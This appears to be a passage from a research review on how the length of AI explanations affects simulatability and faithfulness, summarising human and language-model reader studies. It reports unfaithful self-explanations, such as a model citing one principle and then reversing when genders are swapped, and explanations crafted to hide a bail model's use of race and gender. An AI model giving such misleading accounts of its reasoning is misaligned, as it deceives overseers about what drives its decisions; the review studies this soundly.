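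This benefit isn't well established. The second experiment had only about seven students for each combination of the four texts and two levels of knowledge. Long, Wilson and colleagues (2006), in *Assessing Text Representations With Recognition*, review the results from McNamara's group and find mixed effects on tests of deeper understanding. Gaps sometimes made no difference, sometimes helped knowledgeable readers without affecting beginners, and sometimes helped knowledgeable readers but harmed beginners.

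Research on teaching has found a similar pattern, called the expertise reversal effect. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* defines it as the better of two teaching methods becoming the worse one as learners gain expertise. "Expertise" here means knowledge of a narrow task, not mastery of a profession. In a 1998 study of electrical trainees, Slava Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and John Sweller found that beginners learned best from circuit diagrams with explanatory text built in, while more experienced trainees learned better from the diagrams alone. The usual explanation is that people who don't need the text still have to read it and match it to what they know, which takes up working memory.

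The two lines of research recommend shorter text for knowledgeable readers, but for nearly opposite reasons. In Kalyuga's work, cutting text saves the reader effort, whereas in McNamara's it makes the reader do more, and that effort produces the learning. McNamara's reason applies when someone is studying a model to remember how it works, but a loan officer who has to check one refusal before the next customer arrives gains nothing from working out a missing step.

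### What a writer can safely cut

Words that give the reader nothing to use are the easiest to cut. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared people given no explanation, "placebic" explanations with no usable content, or explanations they could act on. In the test, the average error was 2.87 with no explanation, 3.05 with placebic ones and 2.52 with actionable ones. Participants given actionable explanations were not significantly more satisfied with the practice section than those given none, so a satisfaction survey might not have shown which text was useful.

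True and informative content is also safe to cut if it doesn't bear on the reader's question. If an applicant with a good income, a clean record and a debt of $12,000 asks why the bank refused the loan, the rule about debt is a full answer. If the same person asks whether paying off $3,000 would be enough, they also need to know that no other rule would block the loan. An auditor who wants to check the bank's policy needs all three rules. Pruning by average importance doesn't take these questions into account, so it can remove the one feature that decided an unusual case.

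A writer who doesn't know what readers will ask can start with a summary and provide the details after it instead of deleting them. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) tested this with 32 people, who read about the data behind a property recommendation system and then wrote critiques of the system. Those who got the details step by step wrote the best critiques and found the task about as demanding as those who got only a summary. Showing all the details at once did not consistently lead to better critiques than showing only a summary. People preferred the summaries but did not write better critiques with them. The groups were small, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

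Writers can also leave out what readers would fill in correctly. A loan officer knows from experience what "sound applicant" means, but can't fill in a rule about time in a job that nobody at the bank has mentioned. Beginners may be able to fill in less than it seems. In a separate study of fourth-graders, McNamara and colleagues concluded that adding words that link sentences, without adding explanation, probably wouldn't be enough to help young readers with hard texts. Readers also fill gaps with guesses, some of them wrong. Every participant in the music study assumed at some point that the system used information it didn't have, and one asked about song lyrics even after reading the complete list of features several times.

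## Is an explanation that lets people predict a model also faithful to it?

A shortened explanation can let readers predict most of a model's outputs and still mislead them about what causes those outputs. Unlike simulatability, which depends on the reader, faithfulness depends only on how well the explanation matches the model.

Suppose that a neural network with a million weights makes the bank's loan decisions, and that it has learned to apply exactly the three conditions on income, debt and past defaults. The bank could then offer four kinds of explanation:

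| | People can use it to predict the output | People can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The approval rule | A printout of the million weights |
| **Unfaithful** | A note on the application: "Poor character, so refuse" | Ten pages about the bank's values |

Anyone who reads the note will correctly predict "refuse", but only because the note gives away the answer, a problem researchers call label leakage. The network has no information about character, and the note doesn't help readers predict its decision on the next applicant.

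When people work through the model itself, as they did with the decision sets and trees, the explanation is necessarily faithful because it is the model. An explanation of a hidden model may not be faithful, and it can fall in any of the four cells.

### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

People may accept an explanation simply because it sounds right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this quality plausibility and argue that researchers should never use it as a stand-in for faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

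Better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly led to its output. The system highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve. But the highlighting would never show what the system had relied on.

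They also advise against asking people to judge whether an explanation is faithful, since doing so would require already understanding the model, and anyone who did wouldn't need the explanation. They caution against assuming that a model is "inherently interpretable" because it is described that way. For example, some language-processing models contain attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to a later calculation. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on whether they reflect the model's reasoning.

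Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation of a complex model to be perfectly faithful, because an approximation always loses some information. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness and to say for which tasks or inputs an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. This is more practical for anyone shortening an explanation than a yes-or-no standard, because every simplified version would fail that standard.

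### Is simulatability a special case of faithfulness?

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, argue that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness. They point out that researchers usually test faithfulness by training a second model to predict the first model's outputs from its explanations. Simulatability is the same test with a person as the predictor. If they are right, every simulatable explanation is faithful, but a faithful one, such as a printout of the model's weights, may not be simulatable. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) repeats the claim but also allows a language model as the predictor.

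The argument works only if faithfulness means nothing more than being able to predict outputs from an explanation. Chen and colleagues also describe faithfulness as consistency with the model's own decision process, and the claim doesn't follow from that definition. The note about poor character is a counterexample, because a person or a second model could predict the output from it perfectly.

Researchers define faithfulness differently for different kinds of explanation. According to *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), when an explanation can itself produce outputs, as a rule can, they generally define faithfulness as how closely those outputs match the model's. For explanations that highlight features, they check whether the explanation misses features that matter or includes ones that don't.

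Even without leakage, an explanation can predict every output and name the wrong cause. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that always have the same value in the data. The model $B$ uses one and the explanation $E$ uses the other:

$$B = 1 \text{ if } x_2 \ge 0, \qquad E = 1 \text{ if } x_1 \ge 0$$

Otherwise both give 0. A bank that decides by postcode fits this pattern if $x_2$ is a score for the applicant's postcode and $x_1$ is a matching score for income.

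Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a realistic example from records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail. Their model used race and gender to predict who would flee or commit another crime. They generated explanations with an algorithm that favors having few conditions and closely matching the model's outputs, and they excluded race and gender from some of the explanations. One of these still matched the model's output on 98.2% of test cases, because other features carried much of the same information.

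They showed 41 law students either the model or one of three explanations and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Only 9.1% of those who saw the model said yes, compared with 88% of those who saw the misleading explanation, which left out race and gender but agreed with the model 98.2% of the time. An explanation that mentioned race and gender agreed slightly more often (98.9%), but only 10% of its readers trusted the model. Each percentage comes from about ten people, but the differences are very large. The students didn't have to predict any outputs, but anyone who applied the misleading explanation correctly would have been right about 98% of the time, so it would have scored excellently on an ordinary forward simulation test.

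A better test would use inputs that separate the two features. If a high earner moves to a postcode with a low score, the income explanation predicts approval, but the model, which uses postcode, rejects the application. Counterfactual simulation can therefore reveal an unfaithful explanation that forward simulation misses, but only if the altered inputs break the correlation between income and postcode.

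Perfect prediction on every possible input would be much stronger evidence of faithfulness, but it still wouldn't show which steps the model follows. The approval rule and the three refusal rules always give the same decision, and a program could use either. A programmer looking for a fault in the refusal rules needs to know which the program uses, but an applicant who wants to know which facts matter doesn't.

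Some researchers use the two terms almost interchangeably. For instance, Xie and colleagues present their sub-question experiment as a way to learn how faithful explanations are. But the model had answered the sub-questions separately and may not have gone through those steps to answer the main question, so the result shows that the sub-questions were useful, not that they were faithful.

### Preventing leakage in tests with people

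An explanation can leak the answer without stating it outright. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about what happens to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. The explanation is that someone who runs too hard is likely to be exhausted, so a reader can pick "exhaustion" without reading the question. The paper used a language model to estimate how often human-written explanations leaked the answer, and the result was about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another.

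Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault in itself, since a good reason usually points to its conclusion. But when people see an explanation of the same case they have to predict, researchers can't tell from the test whether the explanation gave a good reason or just restated the answer. Tests with language models as readers have the same weakness. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that when the class labels were hidden, explanations that merely named the class beat every real explanation method.

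Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed two human-subject tests that avoid this. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then reviewed the same examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again. They never saw an explanation of an input they had to predict.

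In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, the model's output and an altered input, then predicted the model's output for the altered input. They did this once without explanations and once with an explanation of the original output. The alteration changed the output in half of the cases, so participants couldn't infer the answer from the original output alone.

The researchers also chose inputs so that the model was right on half of them. Someone who ignored the model and judged only whether a film review was positive would therefore score about 50%. Participants had to answer every question, so a narrow explanation couldn't score well just because people skipped the cases it didn't cover.

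The 32 participants were students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They worked with neural networks that classified either film reviews or census records, and with one of five methods:

- **LIME** gives the weights of five features in a simple linear model that imitates the network near one input.
- **Anchor** gives a rule that makes the same output very likely whenever it applies.
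- **Prototype** shows the most similar typical case and the features that mattered to the comparison.
- **Decision boundary** shows a series of edits that ends by changing the output.
- **Composite** combines the other four.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants received explanations. The first two columns and the last two sort the same answers in different ways.

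| Method | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two figures in bold were statistically significant (p = 0.014 and p = 0.032). With 20 comparisons, about one would pass the usual threshold by chance even if no explanation had any effect, so the evidence for these two is weak. The 95% intervals are also wide, roughly 2 to 20 points for LIME and 1 to 18 for Prototype. Everyone took the test without explanations first, so some of the improvement could come from practice or, in the forward test, from studying the examples twice.

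The results give little support to a simple rule about size. The composite was by far the largest explanation and one of the best rated, but it didn't clearly improve prediction. Very short explanations could fail too. The model rated a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor's whole explanation was the word "bittersweet". That word was enough to account for the original output, but readers had to predict the output when "teary" replaced it. Anchor's explanation no longer applied to the altered review, so it didn't indicate that the output would become negative. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions for this review were correct.

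### Faithful weights that didn't improve prediction

The weights of a linear model are a completely faithful explanation of it, because they are the model. If faithfulness were enough, people who had seen the weights should predict the model's outputs better than people who hadn't. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 173 people and two models that sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake. One was a linear model with a weight for each word, and the other was BERT, a neural language model. People are only about 60% accurate at this task themselves, so participants couldn't rely much on their own judgement.

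For each of 20 training reviews, participants guessed the model's output and then edited the review to make the model less confident. They could see the effect of each edit immediately, and most groups also saw highlighted words that showed what had influenced the model. Ten test reviews, mixed in with the training ones, had no highlighting. Participants always guessed before seeing any explanation of that review, so the explanations couldn't reveal the answer.

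Participants guessed 54.5% of the linear model's outputs correctly if they had seen its weights and 53.1% if they hadn't, which was not a significant difference. None of the explanations of BERT improved prediction either. This is a stronger negative result than Hase and Bansal's, because participants could test their ideas by trying edits, about 225 per person.

Some explanations did help people edit reviews to lower a model's confidence. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT, then showed one group highlighting and 40 cue words from it. On the test reviews, this group lowered BERT's confidence by an average of 23.6 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for people without explanations. LIME and another method that analysed BERT directly gave no clear benefit on the test reviews. People who had seen the linear model's weights lowered its confidence by about 3 points more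 than those who hadn't. The paper reports this difference as significant, but the 95% interval in one of its tables just includes zero.

Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few associations without learning how all the factors combine. Someone who knows that "my family" makes a review look fake can delete those words and lower the model's confidence. To predict the output, they would have to add up the weights of all the words in the review, and they have never seen most of those weights. The full set of weights, like the bank's million-weight printout, is faithful but too large to use. A list of 40 words taken from a model that imitates BERT is less complete and less directly tied to BERT, but people could remember it and act on it.

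### Changing only how faithful the explanation is

Explanation methods usually differ in size and appearance as well as faithfulness, so it is hard to tell which of these affects readers. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by writing the decision rule themselves and setting each explanation's faithfulness, which they call correctness, to an exact level.

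The study's 200 participants saw jagged lines like those on a stock chart and predicted whether a supposed AI would put each one in Class A or Class B. Each line was 200 points long, and the AI's answer depended on one stretch of 30 points, which contained an added peak for Class A or an added valley for Class B. The rest of the line had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the explanation to find the right stretch.

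The explanation was a heat map, with a coloured band over the part of the line that supposedly mattered. At 100% correctness, the whole band covered the right stretch. For 85%, 70% and 55%, the researchers shifted the band sideways so that only that percentage of it overlapped the right stretch, but it otherwise looked the same. Even the fully correct band didn't reveal the answer, because it marked where the shape was but not whether it was a peak or a valley.

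Each participant saw explanations at only one level. They practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each prediction, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Correctness | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | People who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
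| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

For each of the five planned comparisons, the researchers tested whether accuracy was lower at the lower level and whether they could rule out a drop of 10 percentage points, or two extra mistakes in 20 predictions.

| Comparison | Difference in points (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −6.6 (−14.8 to 1.7) | Inconclusive |
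| 70% against 100% | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) | Lower |
| 55% against 100% | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) | Lower |
| 70% against 85% | −8.1 (−14.2 to −1.9) | Lower |
| 55% against 70% | −1.9 (−7.0 to 3.2) | No meaningful difference |

Faithfulness therefore did affect prediction when people had no other information. Baer and colleagues interpret the pattern as a threshold between 70% and 100%, below which further errors do no more harm. However, the group at 70% was already only 4.4 points above chance, so its accuracy could hardly have fallen another 10 points unless the explanations had made people do worse than guessing. A steady decline that stops at chance would fit the averages about as well as a threshold. The 85% result is also uncertain, since the interval includes both no loss and a loss of almost 15 points.

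Individual scores varied widely around the averages. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the answers, while many others stayed near chance. When the explanations were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. Less faithful explanations seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than lowering everyone's score by a similar amount.

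Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 who had predicted well with fully correct explanations, 12 described the right rule, 9 described a wrong one, such as the overall trend of the line, and 2 described none. Some of the nine may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to describe them. Others may have had a wrong theory that usually gave the right answer. One written question isn't enough to tell these possibilities apart, but the answers do show that a high prediction score doesn't establish that someone knows what drives a model.

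At 85% correctness, 17 people described the right rule, but only 8 of them predicted at least 80% of the answers. The other 9 may have known that peaks and valleys mattered but looked at the wrong one because the band was slightly off. Short answers that mentioned "peaks" could also count as right without showing full understanding.

Participants were poor judges of how much they had learned. At 55% correctness, where accuracy was close to guessing, 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at full correctness.

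Because every group in this study had an explanation, the study can't show whether a band with 70% correctness was merely useless or drew attention away from the right place. Real explanation methods also make other kinds of mistakes, such as highlighting several unrelated areas. The study's correctness percentages also don't correspond to scores on the usual faithfulness metrics.

### When faithfulness scores don't track usefulness

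An earlier and larger study found no such benefit from faithfulness. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people to learn how image classifiers behaved. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for seven new images. Some also saw heat maps from one of six methods while they studied, but never during the test.

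The heat maps helped on two of three tasks. In one task, the model used the background to distinguish huskies from wolves. By the last session, people who had seen heat maps from a method called Grad-CAM correctly predicted 84.1% of its outputs, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen none. Three other methods helped people predict the outputs of a model that classified leaves. No method helped with a model that often confused two species of fox.

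Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness by deleting the pixels that a heat map marked as most important and recording how far the model's score dropped. Methods with higher faithfulness scores were no more useful to people, and possibly slightly less useful. They also estimated each heat map's complexity from how well its image file compressed. The least complex maps were the most useful on the husky task, but the relationship was unclear on the leaf task.

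This result is compatible with that of Baer and colleagues, who suggest that complexity may have confounded it. If the more faithful heat maps were also more complex, the difficulty of reading them could have cancelled out the benefit of faithfulness. The deletion score is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. And with only six methods per task, a correlation can easily arise or disappear by chance.

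Saliency shows how an explanation's complexity can matter. This method marks the individual pixels that most affect the output, and it was among the least useful methods for the husky model but the most useful for the leaf model. Colin and colleagues suggest that it broke up a large area of background into scattered specks, which made it hard to see that the husky model relied on the background. The leaf model relied on fine details such as veins, which small marks could show clearly.

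Neither faithfulness nor complexity explained the failure on foxes. The researchers think the heat maps lacked information that people needed. A map can show that a model used the ears, but if both species have similar ears, people also need to know which of their features matter. Simplifying the map wouldn't help, and a more useful explanation would probably have to be longer.

### How shortening affects each property

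Shortening an explanation can make a model easier to predict while making the explanation less faithful. Suppose again that the bank's system also refuses recent hires, and that this condition alone decides 2% of applications. Suppose too that readers misapply the rule on 5% of applications when it includes all four conditions and on 2% when it includes only three. Their predictions would be 95% accurate with the full rule and about 96% accurate with the shorter one, because the drop in errors more than makes up for the missing condition. The shorter rule would therefore predict the system slightly better even though it omits one of the four causes of refusal.

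Shortening an explanation can also make it more faithful but less useful for predicting the decision. If the bank replaces "Poor character, so refuse" with "Debt of $12,000", the shorter note gives the real cause, but readers who don't know the debt limit can no longer tell whether the bank approved the loan. Other cuts can preserve both faithfulness and usefulness for prediction, such as removing a feature that the model never uses.

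Rewarding only short explanations and correct predictions may therefore lead to label leakage. If readers have to predict the same case that the explanation describes, the one-word explanation "refuse" gets a perfect score. Testing readers on other cases removes this advantage. Those cases should include some in which the omitted features change the output, such as a recent hire with a good income, because a sample of typical applicants would contain few of them.

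None of these studies varied an explanation's size and faithfulness separately. Baer and colleagues suggest using their approach to study other properties, including sparsity. In their task, researchers could widen the coloured band or add bands while controlling how much of the right stretch is covered. That would show how much accuracy readers gain from a smaller explanation, and how much faithfulness the explanation can lose before that gain disappears.

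## Do the findings hold when language models write or read the explanations?

Suppose the bank replaces its rules with a language model that reads each application, makes a decision and writes a paragraph explaining why. Readers can check that paragraph only against the model's other decisions, because it is neither the model itself nor a simplified copy of it. Researchers increasingly use a second language model to do the checking, because human readers are slow and expensive. This matters for questions of size because a length that tires a person may have no effect on a model.

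### Testing a self-explanation with a follow-up question

Chen and colleagues use counterfactual simulation to test self-explanations, which are a language model's own accounts of its answers. In their example, a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that the model also answers "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If the model answers "no", its explanation has misled the reader, even though its answer about eagles was right.

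Each explanation gets two scores. Precision is the share of follow-up questions on which the reader's inference matches the model's answer. Generality is how varied those questions are. Both scores leave out questions for which the explanation doesn't imply an answer. Word count is a poor guide to generality, because "all birds can fly" has only four words but implies an answer for every species of bird.

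On general-knowledge questions, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% when it reasoned before answering and 84% when it explained afterwards. In one failure, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, but then answered that pork belly wasn't hard to find. When the researchers tested their method by making models defend answers they had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility barely correlated with its precision.

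These figures don't show how much the explanations helped, because nobody made predictions without them. A reader who knows only that the model answered "yes" about eagles might also guess right about many other birds.

### How much self-explanations help

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* fills this gap by collecting predictions with and without the explanation. Its 28 human participants predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no follow-up questions. They were right 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of about 15 correct predictions in 700, which could be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Longer answers similarly raised confidence without improving judgement in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

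Two language models made the same kind of prediction on a larger set of questions. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15. These gains aren't directly comparable with the human gain because the models could decline to predict, which people could not, and declining probably counted against their accuracy. On one set of questions, the weaker model scored 40.5% without explanations, below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of its improvement may therefore come from answering more often.

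The study compared step-by-step reasoning written before the answer with explanations written afterwards. The step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 30.2 points for the weaker reader and 14.9 for the stronger one, while the explanations written afterwards raised it by 31.5 and 15.6. The extra reasoning steps brought no visible benefit, but the two types differed in content as well as form, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

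Participants' comments suggest how extra detail can mislead readers. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. Although this comparison didn't determine the model's next answer, one participant took it to mean that the model would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a much larger test with 18 language models and 7,000 pairs of cases. Each pair came from real data and usually differed in at most two features. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease, and the reader then predicts its answer for a similar patient in a different age group. Five language models acted as readers, four of which were also among the 18. The researchers express the gain as a share of the improvement that was still possible:

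$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the readers' accuracy with and without the explanation. For Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 81.4%, which is 7.4 of a possible 26 points, or a normalized gain of 28%. Across all 18 models, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the normalized gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

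Much of this gain didn't depend on the model explaining itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced some explanations with ones from models of a different family that had given the same answer. The normalized gain was then 28% to 33%, slightly but consistently lower than the 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. Explanations also made readers less likely to predict wrongly that a model would change its answer. Readers made this mistake 12% to 20% of the time with explanations, compared with 17% to 39% without.

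Self-explanations can also mislead. In 5% to 15% of cases, all five readers made the wrong prediction after seeing one. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that self-explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection and that tests of faithfulness should allow for models that answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues checked how much this randomness mattered for two models. For one, a reader who always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved a normalized gain of 78%, while the explanations achieved 36%, so randomness explains some of the shortfall but not most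 of it.

Their main experiment didn't control length. In a separate comparison, they gave readers either the explanations that Qwen 3 models wrote for users, averaging 135 words, or the models' full reasoning, averaging 722 words. Readers consistently made better predictions with the shorter texts. The researchers suggest that long reasoning may bury the useful information, or that the shorter texts may have helped more because only they were written in response to a request to explain the important features. Cutting the reasoning to 135 words without changing what it covers would help to separate these causes.

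### Does length account for the differences between formats?

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, report word counts alongside the gains, so readers can compare the two. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage.

The models wrote some of the explanations themselves. Others came from feature attribution, which alters parts of the passage to find which ones influence the answer. The researchers put the most influential word or sentence into a fixed template, or had a language model rewrite the evidence more fluently. The table shows averages over the three models, calculated from the published figures. The gain is the increase in predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

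| Explanation | Average words | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 33 | 21.5 |
| Most influential sentence | 37 | 13.8 |
| The same sentence and its most influential word | 46 | 8.6 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 23 | 3.5 |
| Rewritten evidence | 31 | 2.1 |
| Most influential word | 10 | −0.3 |

Longer formats tended to do better, but length can't explain the whole pattern. The rewritten evidence was almost as long as the step-by-step reasoning, but its gain was a tenth as large. The longest format produced the third-largest gain. Naming the most influential word added nine words to the sentence template and reduced the gain by about five points. But when DeepSeek-R1 was the reader predicting one of the models' answers, the gain was 3.9 points with or without the extra words.

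It is also unclear whether the reader saw the passage. The paper's formulas include the passage among the reader's inputs, but the prompts printed in its appendix contain only the questions, the model's first answer and the explanation. If the reader never saw the passage, an explanation that quoted it could help just by supplying missing facts.

Other results in the paper fit this interpretation. For one model, a sentence chosen at random from the passage still gave a gain of 4.5 points. Adding a second and third influential sentence raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. Reasoning from a different model gave an average gain of 19.6 points, nearly as much as the model's own reasoning. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task.

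They also trained small student models to imitate the original ones. These student models did have the passage, and training them on the influential sentences changed their accuracy by no more than one point. Training on step-by-step reasoning helped more, by 15.3 points for one model and 3.3 for another. The reasoning may contain something useful beyond the facts it repeats, but the comparison isn't conclusive because training a model differs from reading an explanation.

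### Changing the length on purpose

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) varied length by asking language models for explanations that were "very concise", "concise", "comprehensive" or "very comprehensive", or by giving no instruction about length. But it measured the explanations' faithfulness, not what a reader could predict from them.

One test of whether a model's explanation is faithful inserts a random word into a question. If the word changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. In one case, a model had to decide whether a text implied that an older man was outdoors. Adding "greyish" to the description of a building changed the model's answer from uncertain to yes, but its explanation mentioned only that the man was sweeping the ground.

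A score that counts only mentions of important words favours long explanations, and an explanation that repeats the entire question gets full marks. To avoid this, the researchers also used the correlation between whether a word mattered and whether the explanation mentioned it. This correlation tends to favour short explanations, because inserted words rarely matter and a long explanation mentions many that don't matter.

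A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 1.4% of inserted words change the answer, the rate Siegel and colleagues found for one model on one dataset. Short explanations mention 50% of the words that matter and 10% of the others, while long ones mention 80% and 40%. The gap is 40 percentage points in both cases, but the correlation between whether a word matters and whether it is mentioned is 0.15 for the short explanations and 0.10 for the long ones. A researcher would choose the long explanations if they scored only the share of important words mentioned, but the short ones if they used only the correlation.

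The researchers propose a third score that combines the results for all five instructions. It measures how well a model's explanations separate important words from unimportant ones at different levels of detail. The score makes comparisons between models fairer, but it doesn't identify the best explanation length for a reader.

Another way to control length is to give each type of explanation the same budget of tokens (words or parts of words). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) does this for highlights of single tokens, pairs of tokens that affect the answer together, and longer spans. Without a common budget, spans could do better just because they show more of the text. In Hong and Roth's experiment, for instance, the sentence template had nearly four times as many words as the single-word template.

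A token budget equalizes the length of explanations, but not how much information they contain or how hard they are to use. The rule about squares modulo 23 would take fewer tokens than the equivalent list of remainders, but most people would need much longer to apply the rule.

### When the reader already knows the answer

Language models are convenient readers because they can make thousands of predictions cheaply. Poché and colleagues examined whether those predictions depend on the explanations at all. They built on ConSim, a 2025 framework for testing explanations with language models instead of people.

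The reader gets a description of the task. Depending on the condition, it may also get examples of another model's outputs, an overview of the concepts that model uses, or explanations of individual examples. It then predicts the model's outputs for new inputs, without explanations of those inputs. The tasks include identifying people's occupations from short biographies and classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

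As in Hase and Bansal's tests, the model was right on half of the inputs, so a reader who always gave the correct answer would score 0.5. But on several datasets, readers scored above 0.7 after seeing only the task description and the class names. Even a reader who matched every correct output would have to reproduce at least 40% of the model's mistakes to reach that score. The readers had no information about this particular model, so they apparently made many of the same mistakes because they found the same inputs difficult.

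Adding explanations made little difference. Three of the four readers improved slightly, and the fourth did worse. Explanations of very different quality could lead to the same score. On a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated dentists with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against someone being a dentist. Both averaged 0.712.

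Poché and colleagues suggest that the readers mostly solved the task themselves instead of working out what the model would do. Telling them to simulate the model generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most with classes that were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where the readers did worse without help. This fits the suggestion but doesn't prove that the readers ignored the explanations.

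The ConSim framework hides the class names to prevent this shortcut. "Surgeon" might become "Class 0", so the reader has to learn what the label means from the examples and explanations. But explanations can reveal the hidden names, which allowed a baseline that did only that to beat every real method. Its explanation for Class 0 was "surgeon", which revealed what the label meant but not how the model makes decisions. This baseline would have scored even better on a test that also rewarded brevity.

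The shortcut is a serious problem for research on size. If a reader's predictions hardly depend on an explanation, cutting it in half will hardly change them, and a researcher could mistake this for evidence that the shorter version is just as useful. Testing readers without any explanation reveals the problem. If they score nearly as well, the full explanation adds little that a shorter version could lose.

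The readers in this study had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. More capable models might use explanations better, but they might also need explanations less. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the two strongest readers gained about 5 points from explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12. Poché and colleagues recommend using several readers, testing more cases that the model gets wrong, and choosing tasks that readers can't easily solve from prior knowledge.

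### What machine readers can show about size

Language models can help test whether shortening an explanation has removed useful information. If a model predicts the bank's decisions well from the full policy but wrongly predicts approvals once the rule about past defaults is cut, it was using that rule. If its accuracy stays the same, either the rule didn't matter for these cases or the model didn't need it.

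Tests with language models as readers are much less informative about human effort. Lage and colleagues found that longer rule sets mainly increased the time people took, rather than reducing their accuracy. A language model's running time depends on its hardware and the number of tokens it processes, so it can't be used to estimate how long a person spends searching for a definition. People in the study by Rawshan and colleagues also made more mistakes when they had to remember a set of rules. A language model normally has the whole explanation available as it answers, and it doesn't get bored during a long series of questions.

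Language models' worse predictions from the 722-word reasoning suggest that they also have limits as readers. But there is no reason to expect models and people to reach their limits at the same length. Extra words that only slow a person down might confuse a language model, or the other way round.

Evidence is mixed on whether language models and people make similar predictions from explanations. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on general-knowledge questions about as well as people agreed with each other (0.49 and 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Their participants had passed a qualification test and followed strict instructions to judge what the explanation implied. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, people could reach their predictions however they liked, and the language model's predictions matched theirs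 only about 60% of the time. The questions had yes-or-no answers, so random guesses would match about half the time.

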